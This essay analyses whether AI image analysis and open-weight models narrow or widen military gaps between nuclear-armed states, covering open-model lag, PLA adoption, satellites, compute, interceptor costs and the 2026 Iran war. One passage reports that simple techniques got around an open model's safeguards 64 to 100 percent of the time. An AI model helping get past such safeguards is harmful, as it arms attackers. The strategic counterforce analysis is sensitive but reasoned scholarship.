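A constant lag does not by itself close the gap between leaders and followers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed models by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. Closed models have been doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the lag and the doubling time stayed the same, that ratio would too, however capable the open models became.

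Reading a limited supply of images is different because software can eventually read them all. Suppose the amount each state's software can read doubles every six months, and the weaker state is always six months behind. The stronger state's software can always read twice as much. But if each state has only 60 units of imagery, the advantage disappears once the weaker state's software can also read 60. A lag of a few months therefore matters most while the software is improving quickly at the task, and much less once both states' software can do it well.

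The published figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind when the test data were public, but eight to ten months behind when the data were private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and finding a hidden launcher is more like a private test. Raschka also cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

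Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a Chinese open-weight model also had strong cyberattack abilities. In their tests, simple techniques got around that model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that another open model matched a closed one from June. AISI concluded that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held since July. These cases suggest that even a leader that restricts access may keep its advantage in general-purpose AI for only about half a year.

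That could change if companies stopped publishing their best weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese AI developers publish theirs, and that other developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. A report by two US congressional committees, including the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), describes this openness as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that efforts to earn money from it have begun. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in 2026 but decided against it. By Raschka's figures, the best open model would be about six months behind instead of three if only American ones were available. Governments could still use the models they had already downloaded.

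Downloading a model is free, but running a very large one takes expensive computers. Smaller models reduce this expense. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less before. A poor state might have to accept software about a year behind the best, but that could be good enough to analyze a modest supply of satellite images.

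### Open models in military hands

Much of the public evidence of military use comes from patents and purchasing notices of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes an October 2024 patent application from China's National University of Defense Technology for processing satellite images with a language model. A user tells the system what to find out about a target, and the system selects the satellite data it needs, prepares them and analyzes the target area. The application names a small version of Llama 2, an open model that the American company Meta had released 15 months earlier.

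Later Chinese models seem to have reached the military faster. Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after the release of DeepSeek's best-known model. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed procurement notices in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They found that a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that could compare images and analyze flight paths. They also found that a PLA laboratory wanted 16 advanced American chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures, so it evidently still needed good hardware even though the models' weights were open.

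The congressional committees traced the PLA's interest in other open models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA used an October 2024 notice to seek models from the Chinese company Zhipu for a military office network, where it could adapt them. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.

Chinese researchers have also benefited from closed models through distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the output of OpenAI and Anthropic models. A company can therefore lose part of its lead by selling access to a model, even if it keeps the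 weights secret.

Commercial firms also supply AI to militaries. CSET examined 338 companies and institutions involved in the PLA's AI-related purchases. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010. This fits Horowitz's expectation that militaries will draw on a civilian industry that already has its own reasons to develop AI.

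Most of these records show what the PLA wanted or what its researchers proposed. The congressional committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Haver warns that inventors and sellers have reasons to exaggerate how well their systems work. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some powerful Chinese institutions remain skeptical of DeepSeek's military value.

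China is also unusual among the weaker nuclear states. It has far fewer warheads than the United States, but its companies make the best open models and it has a large satellite fleet. The evidence therefore supports the view that the software gap between China and the United States is narrowing. It is weak evidence that Pakistan or North Korea could make similar use of the same models, because they would have to adapt them with far less money and expertise.

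### When the leader is slow to change

Better access to software helps a weaker state only if its military can use it. Advocates of the narrowing argument say that leading militaries are often the slowest to change, and Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 with HMS *Furious*. Britain was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so its admirals used carrier aircraft mainly to help battleships aim. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and needed to project power across the Pacific, so they came to see the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack on its own. By the Second World War, those two navies had transformed naval warfare and Britain had fallen behind.

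Horowitz found a similar reluctance in the US Navy, which chose a drone that refuels piloted aircraft over an advanced armed one. If AI made it sensible to replace a few expensive aircraft with many cheap drones, an air force led by fighter pilots might resist for years, and a rival with fewer fighter pilots could switch first.

But a follower may be unable to master an innovation that disrupts the leader. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018, the Chinese navy was only beginning to become competent at it after two decades of work. The states that overtook Britain were large naval powers with shipyards and trained crews, so their success shows that a strong state can overtake the leader, not that a weak one can catch up.

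AI analysis may also be the wrong kind of innovation to cause such an upset. Project Maven did not threaten anyone's career or change how the armed forces were organized, so Horowitz considered it relatively easy to adopt. In the later essay, he argues that leading powers tend to strengthen their position when a new technology lets them do a familiar job better. The United States has little reason to resist software that helps its analysts read more images.

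The same software would be easy for weaker militaries to adopt, for the same reason. Horowitz expected countries with substantial militaries and information economies to copy programs like Maven fairly quickly. In the example with 60 units of imagery, the weaker state reaches 1 to 1 by analyzing all the imagery it buys, even if the leader does the same. The fourth premise can therefore be weaker than it first appears. The weaker state has to adopt the software about as well as the leader to close the gap in analysis, and has to adopt it better only to overtake the leader.

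Turning analysis into attacks requires more change. To strike a launcher before it moves, the people who run satellites, interpret images and fire missiles have to share data within minutes. Davis notes that American agencies guard their information under different classification rules, and that the Pentagon had no general way to connect its many AI systems. A smaller military might have fewer agencies to connect, but its leaders might trust their officers less. China seems to be trying to move quickly. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the PLA's use of prototypes and short purchasing schedules, and recommends that the United States reform its system in response.

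### Narrower gaps between many states

If all four premises held, the effects would reach well beyond the United States and China. Horowitz describes a scenario in which commercial AI supplies most of what militaries need. Companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers, and their governments could use what they develop. The competition would be more like the late nineteenth-century rivalry over steel and chemicals, when several countries industrialized at once, than like the two-sided space race. Military gaps could narrow between many states because none of them could keep a technical lead for long.

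Horowitz suggests that once states have systems of similar quality, they may compete by having more of them. For nuclear-armed rivals, this could mean more satellites to supply the software with data or more missiles to use its results, and a rich state can usually afford more of both. Skill in using shared technology would also matter more. In 1940, Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out how to use them together.

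Davis reached a similar conclusion about technical leads in 2019. Davis expected the United States and its allies to benefit first from AI that could combine data from many sensors, but thought that China and Russia would eventually build their own versions and find countermeasures. Davis therefore considered temporary advantages "unlikely to yield lasting military predominance", and thought competition could even be stabilizing if it preserved a balance of power. Open models have quickly matched closed ones, which supports the forecast that technical leads would be temporary, at least for general-purpose software.

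Even a temporary lead can matter. A state that gained the ability to disarm its rival would need it only once, and the rival might take years to build the submarines or launchers that would restore its security. The leading state can also renew its advantage by adopting a better model each time the others catch up.

How long a military lead lasts also depends on how quickly each state can connect the software to its satellites and missiles, which takes much longer than downloading a model. Suppose one state gets the software six months before its rival and connects it in two years, while the rival takes four. The first state would have a working system two and a half years earlier, and only six months of that lead would come from getting the software first.

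## The argument that leading states gain more

Better software helps a weaker state catch up only if that state has data it cannot yet analyze. The opposing argument is that the leading states hold most of the unanalyzed data and most of the other things that make analysis useful. To threaten nuclear forces, a state needs sensors to supply the software with data, secret images and signals to train it, computers to run it, secure networks to carry the results, and long-range precision weapons to act on them. These inputs are complements to the software, so the more of them a state has, the more it gains from the software. They also cost much more than software and take longer to build. If the leading states do hold most of these inputs, and the inputs do make the software more valuable, giving every nuclear-armed state the same program would widen the gaps between them.

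### Who holds the unread data

The narrowing argument relies on the rule that a state can use only data it has both collected and analyzed, but with different numbers the same rule widens the gap. Suppose the leader collects 100 units of data a day and analyzes 20, while the follower collects 15 and analyzes 10. Software that analyzes everything collected would increase the leader's usable intelligence fivefold, to 100 units, and the follower's by half, to 15. The leader would go from having twice as much usable intelligence as the follower to having nearly seven times as much.

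The result depends on how much each state collects for every unit it can read. Here the leader collects 5 units for each one it reads and the follower collects 1.5, so the software widens the gap by a factor of 5/1.5, or about 3.3. In the earlier example, where both states bought 60 units, the leader collected 3 units for each one it read and the follower collected 30, so the gap narrowed tenfold. To get back to 2 to 1 by buying more data, the follower in the new example would need 50 units a day, more than three times its present supply.

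The backlog that led the Pentagon to create Project Maven apparently persists. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security, said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that the United States still collects data faster than its analysts can review it. A state with few satellites is unlikely to have a comparable backlog of images, although it might have years of intercepted radio traffic that nobody has studied.

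A backlog also lets a state improve without its rivals noticing. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see a country fill the ocean with sensors or build a huge missile defense, but might not know that it had become much better at processing data it already collected.

### Why frequent pictures matter more with fast software

Frequent pictures matter most for mobile launchers. Suppose the leading state photographs a region every 18 minutes and the follower, with a tenth as many satellites, every three hours. Analysts in both states need three hours to interpret a picture. Just before a new result arrives, the leading state's latest information is 3 hours and 18 minutes old, and the follower's is six hours old. The table shows the area that a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could have reached in that time, before and after both states acquire software that interprets pictures instantly.

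| | Leader's search area | Follower's search area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading takes three hours | 55,000 km² | 181,000 km² | 1 to 3.3 |
| Reading is instant | 450 km² | 45,000 km² | 1 to 100 |

The software shrinks the follower's search area by 75 percent and the leader's by 99 percent. The leader gains more because slow reading of satellite images had been wasting most of its advantage in satellites. The difference would be smaller in practice because a missile takes time to arrive. With a half-hour flight, the follower's search area would go from about 3 times the leader's to about 19 times. That is still a large increase, and a state with faster or closer missiles would benefit more.

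### How unevenly states own satellites

The United States has been adding reconnaissance satellites very quickly. The space news site Payload, using data from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, reported that the country launched 122 military payloads in 2024. Of these, 106 were for the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. Europe launched one. For 2025, Permyakov, in *Statistics of Earth Remote Sensing Satellite Launches and Industry Trends in 2025*, gives these figures:

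| State | Civil and commercial observation satellites launched | Military reconnaissance satellites launched |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 130 | 85 |
| China | 75 | 9 |
| Russia | 28 | some, number not given |
| France | 20 | 1 |

The civil figures overstate the number of satellites that could help find a missile launcher, because they include weather satellites as well as 26 American and 10 French satellites that track ships. The military figures show a wider gap.

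China is nevertheless a leading state in this respect, having gone from poor imagery to a satellite fleet second only to the American one in about fifteen years. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, reports that the Chinese armed forces have access to more than 510 satellites that can collect intelligence with cameras, radar or radio receivers. According to The Wire China (2026), each pixel in the images from China's best high-resolution satellite in 2011 covered 100 square meters, too coarse to track particular objects. A Chinese military satellite launched in 2023 can probably follow objects the size of a car across the Indo-Pacific from about 36,000 kilometers up.

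The other nuclear-armed states are much further behind. Russia has advanced reconnaissance satellites, but the U.S. Space Force describes the Russian space program as short of money and increasingly reliant on commercial suppliers. Russia made only 17 launches in 2025, compared with an average of more than 26 a year from 1995 to 2015. France had 17 military satellites of all kinds in August 2025 and Israel had 12, according to SlashGear's *Which Country Has The Most Active Military Satellites?* In 2025, Pakistan launched its first domestically produced observation satellite, and India lost a radar satellite when the rocket carrying it failed.

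Many countries now own satellites. OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* counts 109 that had launched at least one by the end of 2025, although the ability to launch them remains concentrated. Governments can also buy finished satellites. The Finnish company ICEYE has sold radar satellites to eight governments, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards allegedly bought an imaging satellite from a Chinese company in 2024 for $36 million. At that price, 85 satellites would cost about $3.1 billion. A smaller power could afford a few satellites, but it would need many more to track launchers.

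### Computing power

AI computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's supply since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else, including the seven other nuclear-armed states. The Carnegie Endowment found in June 2026 that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seemed to have less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

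Export controls help keep China behind. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. The share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling makes up for some of the shortfall. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

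Those estimates imply that China has the equivalent of about two million H100 chips, while the Chinese military laboratory described earlier wanted 16 chips to run open models for its research. Once a state can process every image it collects, more chips do not help with this task, so the United States cannot necessarily analyze seven times as many pictures as China. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to prevent China from reading its satellite pictures. It may be a more serious problem for North Korea, although even North Korea would probably run out of pictures to analyze before it ran out of computing power.

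Computing power could matter much more if states use AI for scientific research and weapons design, because that work isn't limited to analyzing a fixed amount of data. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether a country with ten times as much computing power as its adversary could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace, a question they consider unresolved. They also propose measuring how long a government would need to redirect computers to national purposes in an emergency. This is an issue for the United States, where private companies own most of the chips.

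### Weapons, networks and money

Better analysis can also leave a state with more targets than it can attack. Suppose two states can each find 10 enemy launchers, but one has 100 suitable missiles and the other has 10. At first, each can attack 10 launchers. If both acquire software that lets them find 50, the first can attack all 50, while the second can still attack only 10 because it has no more missiles.

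The U.S. Space Force sees China's satellites and its growing stock of long-range weapons as a combined threat. Such weapons often depend on satellites for navigation. China's military lost access to the American GPS system in 1996 while firing rockets near Taiwan, and the government decided to build its own system, BeiDou. Semafor's *US-China space race intensifies* (2026) counts 56 satellites in BeiDou, compared with 31 in GPS. China no longer depends on GPS, but only after a long and expensive national program that Pakistan or North Korea could hardly copy.

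The United States spends heavily on all these inputs. According to Permyakov, the National Reconnaissance Office pays three companies $300 million to $400 million a year for commercial imagery, on top of what its own satellites collect. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has signed a $200 million contract for data and services from 13 companies, in addition to its $700 million plan for labeling images. Pruet and colleagues report that American spending on defense research in 2016 was over seven times that of all other OECD countries combined. The OECD includes Britain, France and Israel but not China or Russia, so this figure is evidence of a wide lead over allies but little evidence about the two main rivals.

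A well-funded military will not necessarily use the results well. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If American agencies are slow to connect their systems, they will leave part of their advantage unused.

### Military AI that does not spread

So far, both states have had the same software. In the second scenario in Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, they may not, because the most important military AI comes from research that only militaries can use. Another state cannot buy it from a company or download it. It would have to steal the technology, as Soviet spies did with the atomic bomb, or work out how to imitate it from what it could observe.

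Horowitz's main example is a program that coordinates an entire military operation at machine speed. Few companies need anything similar, except perhaps to run a large factory. Such a program would also have to work with classified sensors and weapons, so a foreign engineer who obtained its code might still be unable to use it. A system for finding mobile launchers could also be hard for other states to copy if its developers trained it on secret recordings of the launchers' radio signals.

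Cost, like secrecy, could favor the leading states. Horowitz expects AI to help "the rich get richer" in military power if only the richest countries and companies can afford the computing power to train advanced systems. Pruet and colleagues similarly suggest that only the United States and perhaps China could develop the most important abilities if these require far more computing power than anyone has yet used.

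The evidence since 2018 supports the scenario's claim about secrecy more than its claim about cost. Training the best general models has become extremely expensive, but Chinese companies have continued to publish models that trail the leaders by months, so others can use these models without paying to train them. Publishing a model does not, however, spread secret training data or the connections between military systems.

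Even in this scenario, the present leader might not stay ahead. Horowitz expected upheaval among the great powers, but no general narrowing of the gap between strong and weak states. If China adopted battle-management programs sooner than the United States, or trusted them more, power in the Asia-Pacific could shift toward China. Smaller nuclear powers would fall behind both countries.

### When interceptors cost less than missiles

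Pimpale argues that an AI lead could also change the economics of nuclear forces. A state that attacks first will probably miss some of its victim's missiles, so it needs interceptors, missiles that destroy other missiles in flight. The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of an additional weapon with the price of neutralizing it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If the weaker state spends $100 million on 100 more missiles, the stronger state has to spend $1 billion to stop them.

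Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design, testing and management that make aerospace products expensive. If the leading state's interceptors then cost $100,000 each and its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leading state could stop 100 additional missiles for $10 million. The rival would have to spend $100 million to build those missiles, and could no longer protect its deterrent by adding more.

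This example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts that military hardware in general will become about ten times cheaper. That would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, which would even the ratio but not invert it.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to producing and delivering what they sold. Even if AI made all the research, sales and administration free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. To cut total costs tenfold, the companies would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. A hundredfold reduction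 would require cutting production costs by about 97 or 98 percent.

Pimpale replies that production costs include a lot of engineering and overpriced components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost a few thousand. But much of the difference exists because manufacturers sell so few. If an interceptor costs $1 billion to develop, that adds $10 million to the price of each one in an order of 100, but only $10,000 in an order of 100,000. Mass production would therefore provide much of the saving without AI, and would leave less research cost per interceptor for AI to cut.

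The attacker may also need several interceptors for each missile. In an earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors with an accuracy of 55 percent. If misses are independent, four interceptors would stop a missile about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.45⁴), so the current stock would be enough for 11 missiles. At $100,000 each, four interceptors would still be cheaper than a $1 million missile. But if the missile also released nine cheap decoys that looked like real warheads, stopping them all would take 40 interceptors and cost $4 million, more than the missile and its decoys.

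The most doubtful assumption is that the rival's costs would stay the same. Pimpale estimated the American lead over China at seven months, though either country could be ahead by the 2030s. Suppose AI steadily makes the leader's weapons a hundred times cheaper over five years, and the rival's costs follow the same path seven months later. At any moment, the rival's costs would be about 1.7 times what they would be without the delay (100^(7/60)). The leader's interceptor would still cost nearly six times as much as the rival's missile. The leader would need to be two and a half years ahead to make the two prices equal, and five years ahead to reach Pimpale's ratio of 1 to 10.

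Pimpale argues that the lead could grow, because AI might speed up its own development and governments might stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. The argument fits Russia better than China, since Pimpale expects Russia to depend on open models several years behind the best ones. But Russia would still have its existing missiles, and the leader would have to pay for enough interceptors to stop those as well as any new ones.

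Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years before it could carry out a disarming strike, and acknowledges that experiments would limit the pace of research. If physical tests take up 40 percent of a development program, AI that completes everything else instantly would make the program only 2.5 times as fast. Pimpale also envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $10 billion at $100,000 each but $1 trillion at $10 million each. Automated engineering is the most plausible part of the forecast, because AI already does a great deal of software work. It is much harder to believe that production costs would fall a hundredfold and that a rival could not achieve the same reduction.

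### What an AI lead can buy

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even a large lead would let one nuclear-armed state dominate another. They told 80,000 Hours that as long as the weaker state has a secure second strike, it can resist on the matters it cares about most. The outcome of a confrontation then depends less on resources than on which government will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic weight of North Korea. Yet Washington has not been able to dictate to Moscow or Pyongyang on their core interests. A lead in AI could add to Washington's advantages and still not give it that power.

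If the leading state could not destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, it could try to block the rival's orders to retaliate or intercept the surviving missiles. Blocking the orders might not be enough, because submarines may already carry instructions. British submarines have a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy cites a possible American missile defense that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might intercept North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

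Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect weaker states to respond. A rival could disperse its launchers or build more of them, often without advanced technology. This is a serious problem for Pimpale's argument, which requires the leader to build large, visible systems while its rivals fall behind. It is less of a problem for the argument about unread data, because rivals may not realize they need to respond.

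The disagreement also depends on whether a strike has to succeed completely to be useful. Winter-Levy describes an academic view in which destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favored damage limitation instead. On that view, a state that can reduce the damage it would suffer can make more credible threats, so it gains bargaining power well before it can fully disarm a rival. The advantage would be greatest against small arsenals like North Korea's, because missile defenses might stop some of the few surviving warheads.

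On the academic view, therefore, a leading state can gain a great deal of intelligence but very little political power. On the damage-limitation view, the same gain is much more valuable. Better data about software or satellites cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how much destruction a government would risk for a particular goal.

### The claim of a strategic monopoly

Some writers expect future AI to overturn the nuclear balance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argues that it would speed up every kind of military innovation. The paper distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals with new drones or cyberweapons while nuclear deterrence remained intact. A "strategic monopoly"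 would remove deterrence as well, leaving rivals at that state's mercy.

Their possible routes to a monopoly include finding all submarines and mobile launchers, a missile defense that stops any retaliation, and inventions that nobody has imagined. The first is a much larger claim than that present data analysis will improve, although the two sound similar. A program that labels trucks in satellite pictures can be extremely useful without being able to invent a new way to detect submarines. Its success or failure is therefore only weak evidence about whether a monopoly is coming.

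Pruet and colleagues consider what such inventions might mean for submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, the world would see a century of progress by 2040. The last of the twelve planned American *Columbia*-class submarines would then face sensors that its designers had not expected until fifty years after its retirement. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the paper describes wide disagreement about how much AI will accelerate science. It also distinguishes gradual improvements, which give rivals time to adapt, from sudden ones, which could make even a small lead decisive.

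In 2018, Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country would gain a lead in general AI large enough to secure its position before others caught up. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say very rapid progress could change their conclusions about deterrence. They expect a dangerous period if AI improves faster than the threatened states can protect their forces. The leading state would also face delays, because it would still have to test the new systems, change its military plans and persuade its leaders to stake the country's survival on a strike that nobody had ever tried.

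## What the wars of 2025 and 2026 show

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran has very few satellites, yet it hit American bases across the Middle East. Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), which carries an Associated Press investigation, counts more than 115 strikes by Iran and allied militias that damaged 26 sites through August. The war supports the argument that AI analysis narrows gaps in military power if cheap images and shared software helped Iran aim. But if Iran's best information came from Chinese and Russian satellites, the war partly supports the opposing argument, because Iran was relying on states that already had large satellite fleets.

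### Labeled pictures of American forces

According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, the Chinese company MizarVision, founded in 2021, operates no satellites of its own. It runs image-recognition software over pictures that other companies have taken, marks the aircraft, ships and air-defense batteries in them, and posts the results on social media. FlightGlobal and Zwartz and Calderwood (2026), in *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*, an exclusive for Australia's ABC News, describe these posts from the days around the start of the war:

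| Date | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Patriot air-defense systems at Prince Sultan Air Base, Saudi Arabia |
| February 26 | Aircraft on the deck of the carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford*; the carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* apparently meeting a supply ship off Oman; fighters, tankers and transports on Diego Garcia |
| February 27 | Dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan; seven F-22 fighters parked and four on the runway at Ovda, Israel |
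| February 28 | Patriot batteries around Al Udeid Air Base, Qatar; the flight of a patrol aircraft toward the *Lincoln*'s operating area |

Observers disagree about who took the pictures. A group of Chinese scholars and former military officers concluded from satellite orbits that most came from American and European companies. Two American companies, Vantor and Planet Labs, deny supplying MizarVision, and Planet says it checked that the wartime images were not its own. The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* that MizarVision seems to buy many images from China's Jilin satellites. If he is right, Washington had little power to stop the supply.

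It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributed. A trained person can easily recognize an airborne radar plane on a runway, and Iran surely has such people. Software helps more with volume. FlightGlobal points out that it can search thousands of pictures for important aircraft and ships, a job that once took many analysts. MizarVision did this across a whole region and gave the results away, so a government could have used them without having any AI of its own. The case is therefore better evidence that useful data have become cheap than that Iran was short of analysts.

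The company also has reasons to exaggerate. It claims on its website that it tracked the American buildup "months in advance" of the operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, yet that operation surprised the Chinese government. The former CIA official Dennis Wilder suspects that Chinese intelligence now wants such companies to advertise how much they can see.

### From a published picture to a strike

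Less than 48 hours after MizarVision's post of February 27, Iran attacked Prince Sultan and fatally wounded an American service member. The posts and the attack are well documented, but the evidence connecting them is a classified assessment. A source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Zwartz and Calderwood that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using MizarVision's images to help choose targets. A second American official confirmed the assessment. The agency source argued that Iran had attacked the equipment shown in the images as well as the bases.

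Nobody has published evidence that any strike depended on MizarVision's images. FlightGlobal said it was unclear whether Iran had used them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer found American officials and experts divided over whether such companies posed a real threat. When the US government imposed sanctions in May, the State Department's *Fact Sheet* accused MizarVision of having "published open-source images" of American activity, but accused another Chinese firm, The Earth Eye, of having "provided satellite imagery to Iran".

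A match between the posts and the attacks proves little by itself, because MizarVision covered so many of the main bases. Suppose it had labeled eight of the ten largest bases in the region, and Iran attacked five of the ten without seeing the images. On average, four of those five would still have appeared in the posts.

Mobile equipment is a better test, because Iran could not have learned its position from an old map. Ynet reported that in the first two days of the war, Iran hit portable radars at Prince Sultan and at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. MizarVision had identified the radars and launchers of an American missile-defense battery in Jordan. This fits the intelligence source's account, though Iran could have found the radars in other ways.

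Iran had other ways to observe US bases. *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases* (Johnson, Andringa and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Revolutionary Guards may have used a satellite they bought from a Chinese company to prepare a strike on Prince Sultan Air Base on March 14. According to L'Orient Today, the satellite photographed the base on March 13, 14 and 15, so it could have helped Iran both choose targets and assess the damage.

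The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* relays a CNN report on another strike on the same base. The March 27 strike injured 12 soldiers and destroyed a radar plane. Two American officials said that Russian satellites had played a vital role, and CNN found that such satellites had passed overhead shortly before Iranian attacks. The officials' account is stronger evidence than the orbits, because reconnaissance satellites regularly pass over most of the world and one would often have been overhead before an attack anyway.

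Finding some targets required no satellite. Vandermeersch's *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (2026) found that Google Maps labeled the headquarters and a gym at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, both of which Iran destroyed. Reviews of the gym indicated when it was busiest. The Financial Times reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had received several warnings that adversaries were using commercial phone-location data to track or target its personnel.

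The best-supported link between foreign images and a deadly attack concerns a later strike, on July 17, when Iranian missiles hit housing at Muwaffaq Salti and killed three American soldiers. According to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026), American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources before and after the attack. They did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement, and Beijing rejected the allegation. Analysts cautioned that the images were probably only part of what Iran knew. The officials did not say that AI had labeled the images.

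Karahacıoğlu (2026), summarizing a later CNN report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, adds that Chinese data had made Iran better at tracking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The data reportedly allowed Iran to time attacks with fairly simple drones that it could not steer in flight. If so, good data partly made up for simple weapons. This complicates the argument that leading states gain more, which rests on the premise that a state needs advanced weapons to make much use of better analysis. CNN's sources also credited Russian help and Iran's growing combat experience, so the improvement cannot be attributed to Chinese data alone.

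### Cutting off the supply

Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how the company restricted access to these pictures in three steps:

- On March 6, it began holding back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days.
- On March 11, it lengthened the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases.
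- On April 4, it stopped regular releases indefinitely, with effect from about March 8, and began to consider exceptions case by case.

Planet said the US government had asked all satellite companies to take the last step voluntarily. Vantor also limited access but said it had received no explicit request. American licenses allow the government to order such restrictions, a power known as shutter control that it has never formally used. In 2001 it instead bought all the available time over Afghanistan on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution, but buying up the market would be far harder now.

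These delays protect aircraft that move between bases much better than they protect buildings. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem and doubted that an indefinite ban added much. Lair and others suspected that the government also wanted to avoid embarrassing pictures. The restrictions hindered journalists, who had used Planet's images to document damage to American bases and an American strike on a school.

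They may have hurt Iran very little. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iran kept receiving pictures from elsewhere and published satellite images of more than a hundred of its own strikes. Washington Post reporters checked these against older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones, and they appeared genuine. The deadly attack of July 17 came more than three months after Planet's indefinite ban.

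Satellite images are also cheap for those who can buy them. CJR reports that Airbus, the European aerospace company, charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image. At $300 each, one image a day of all 26 damaged sites would cost about $2.8 million a year, less than a tenth of what Iran reportedly paid for its satellite. Airbus says it complies with sanctions, so Iran would presumably have had to buy through a middleman.

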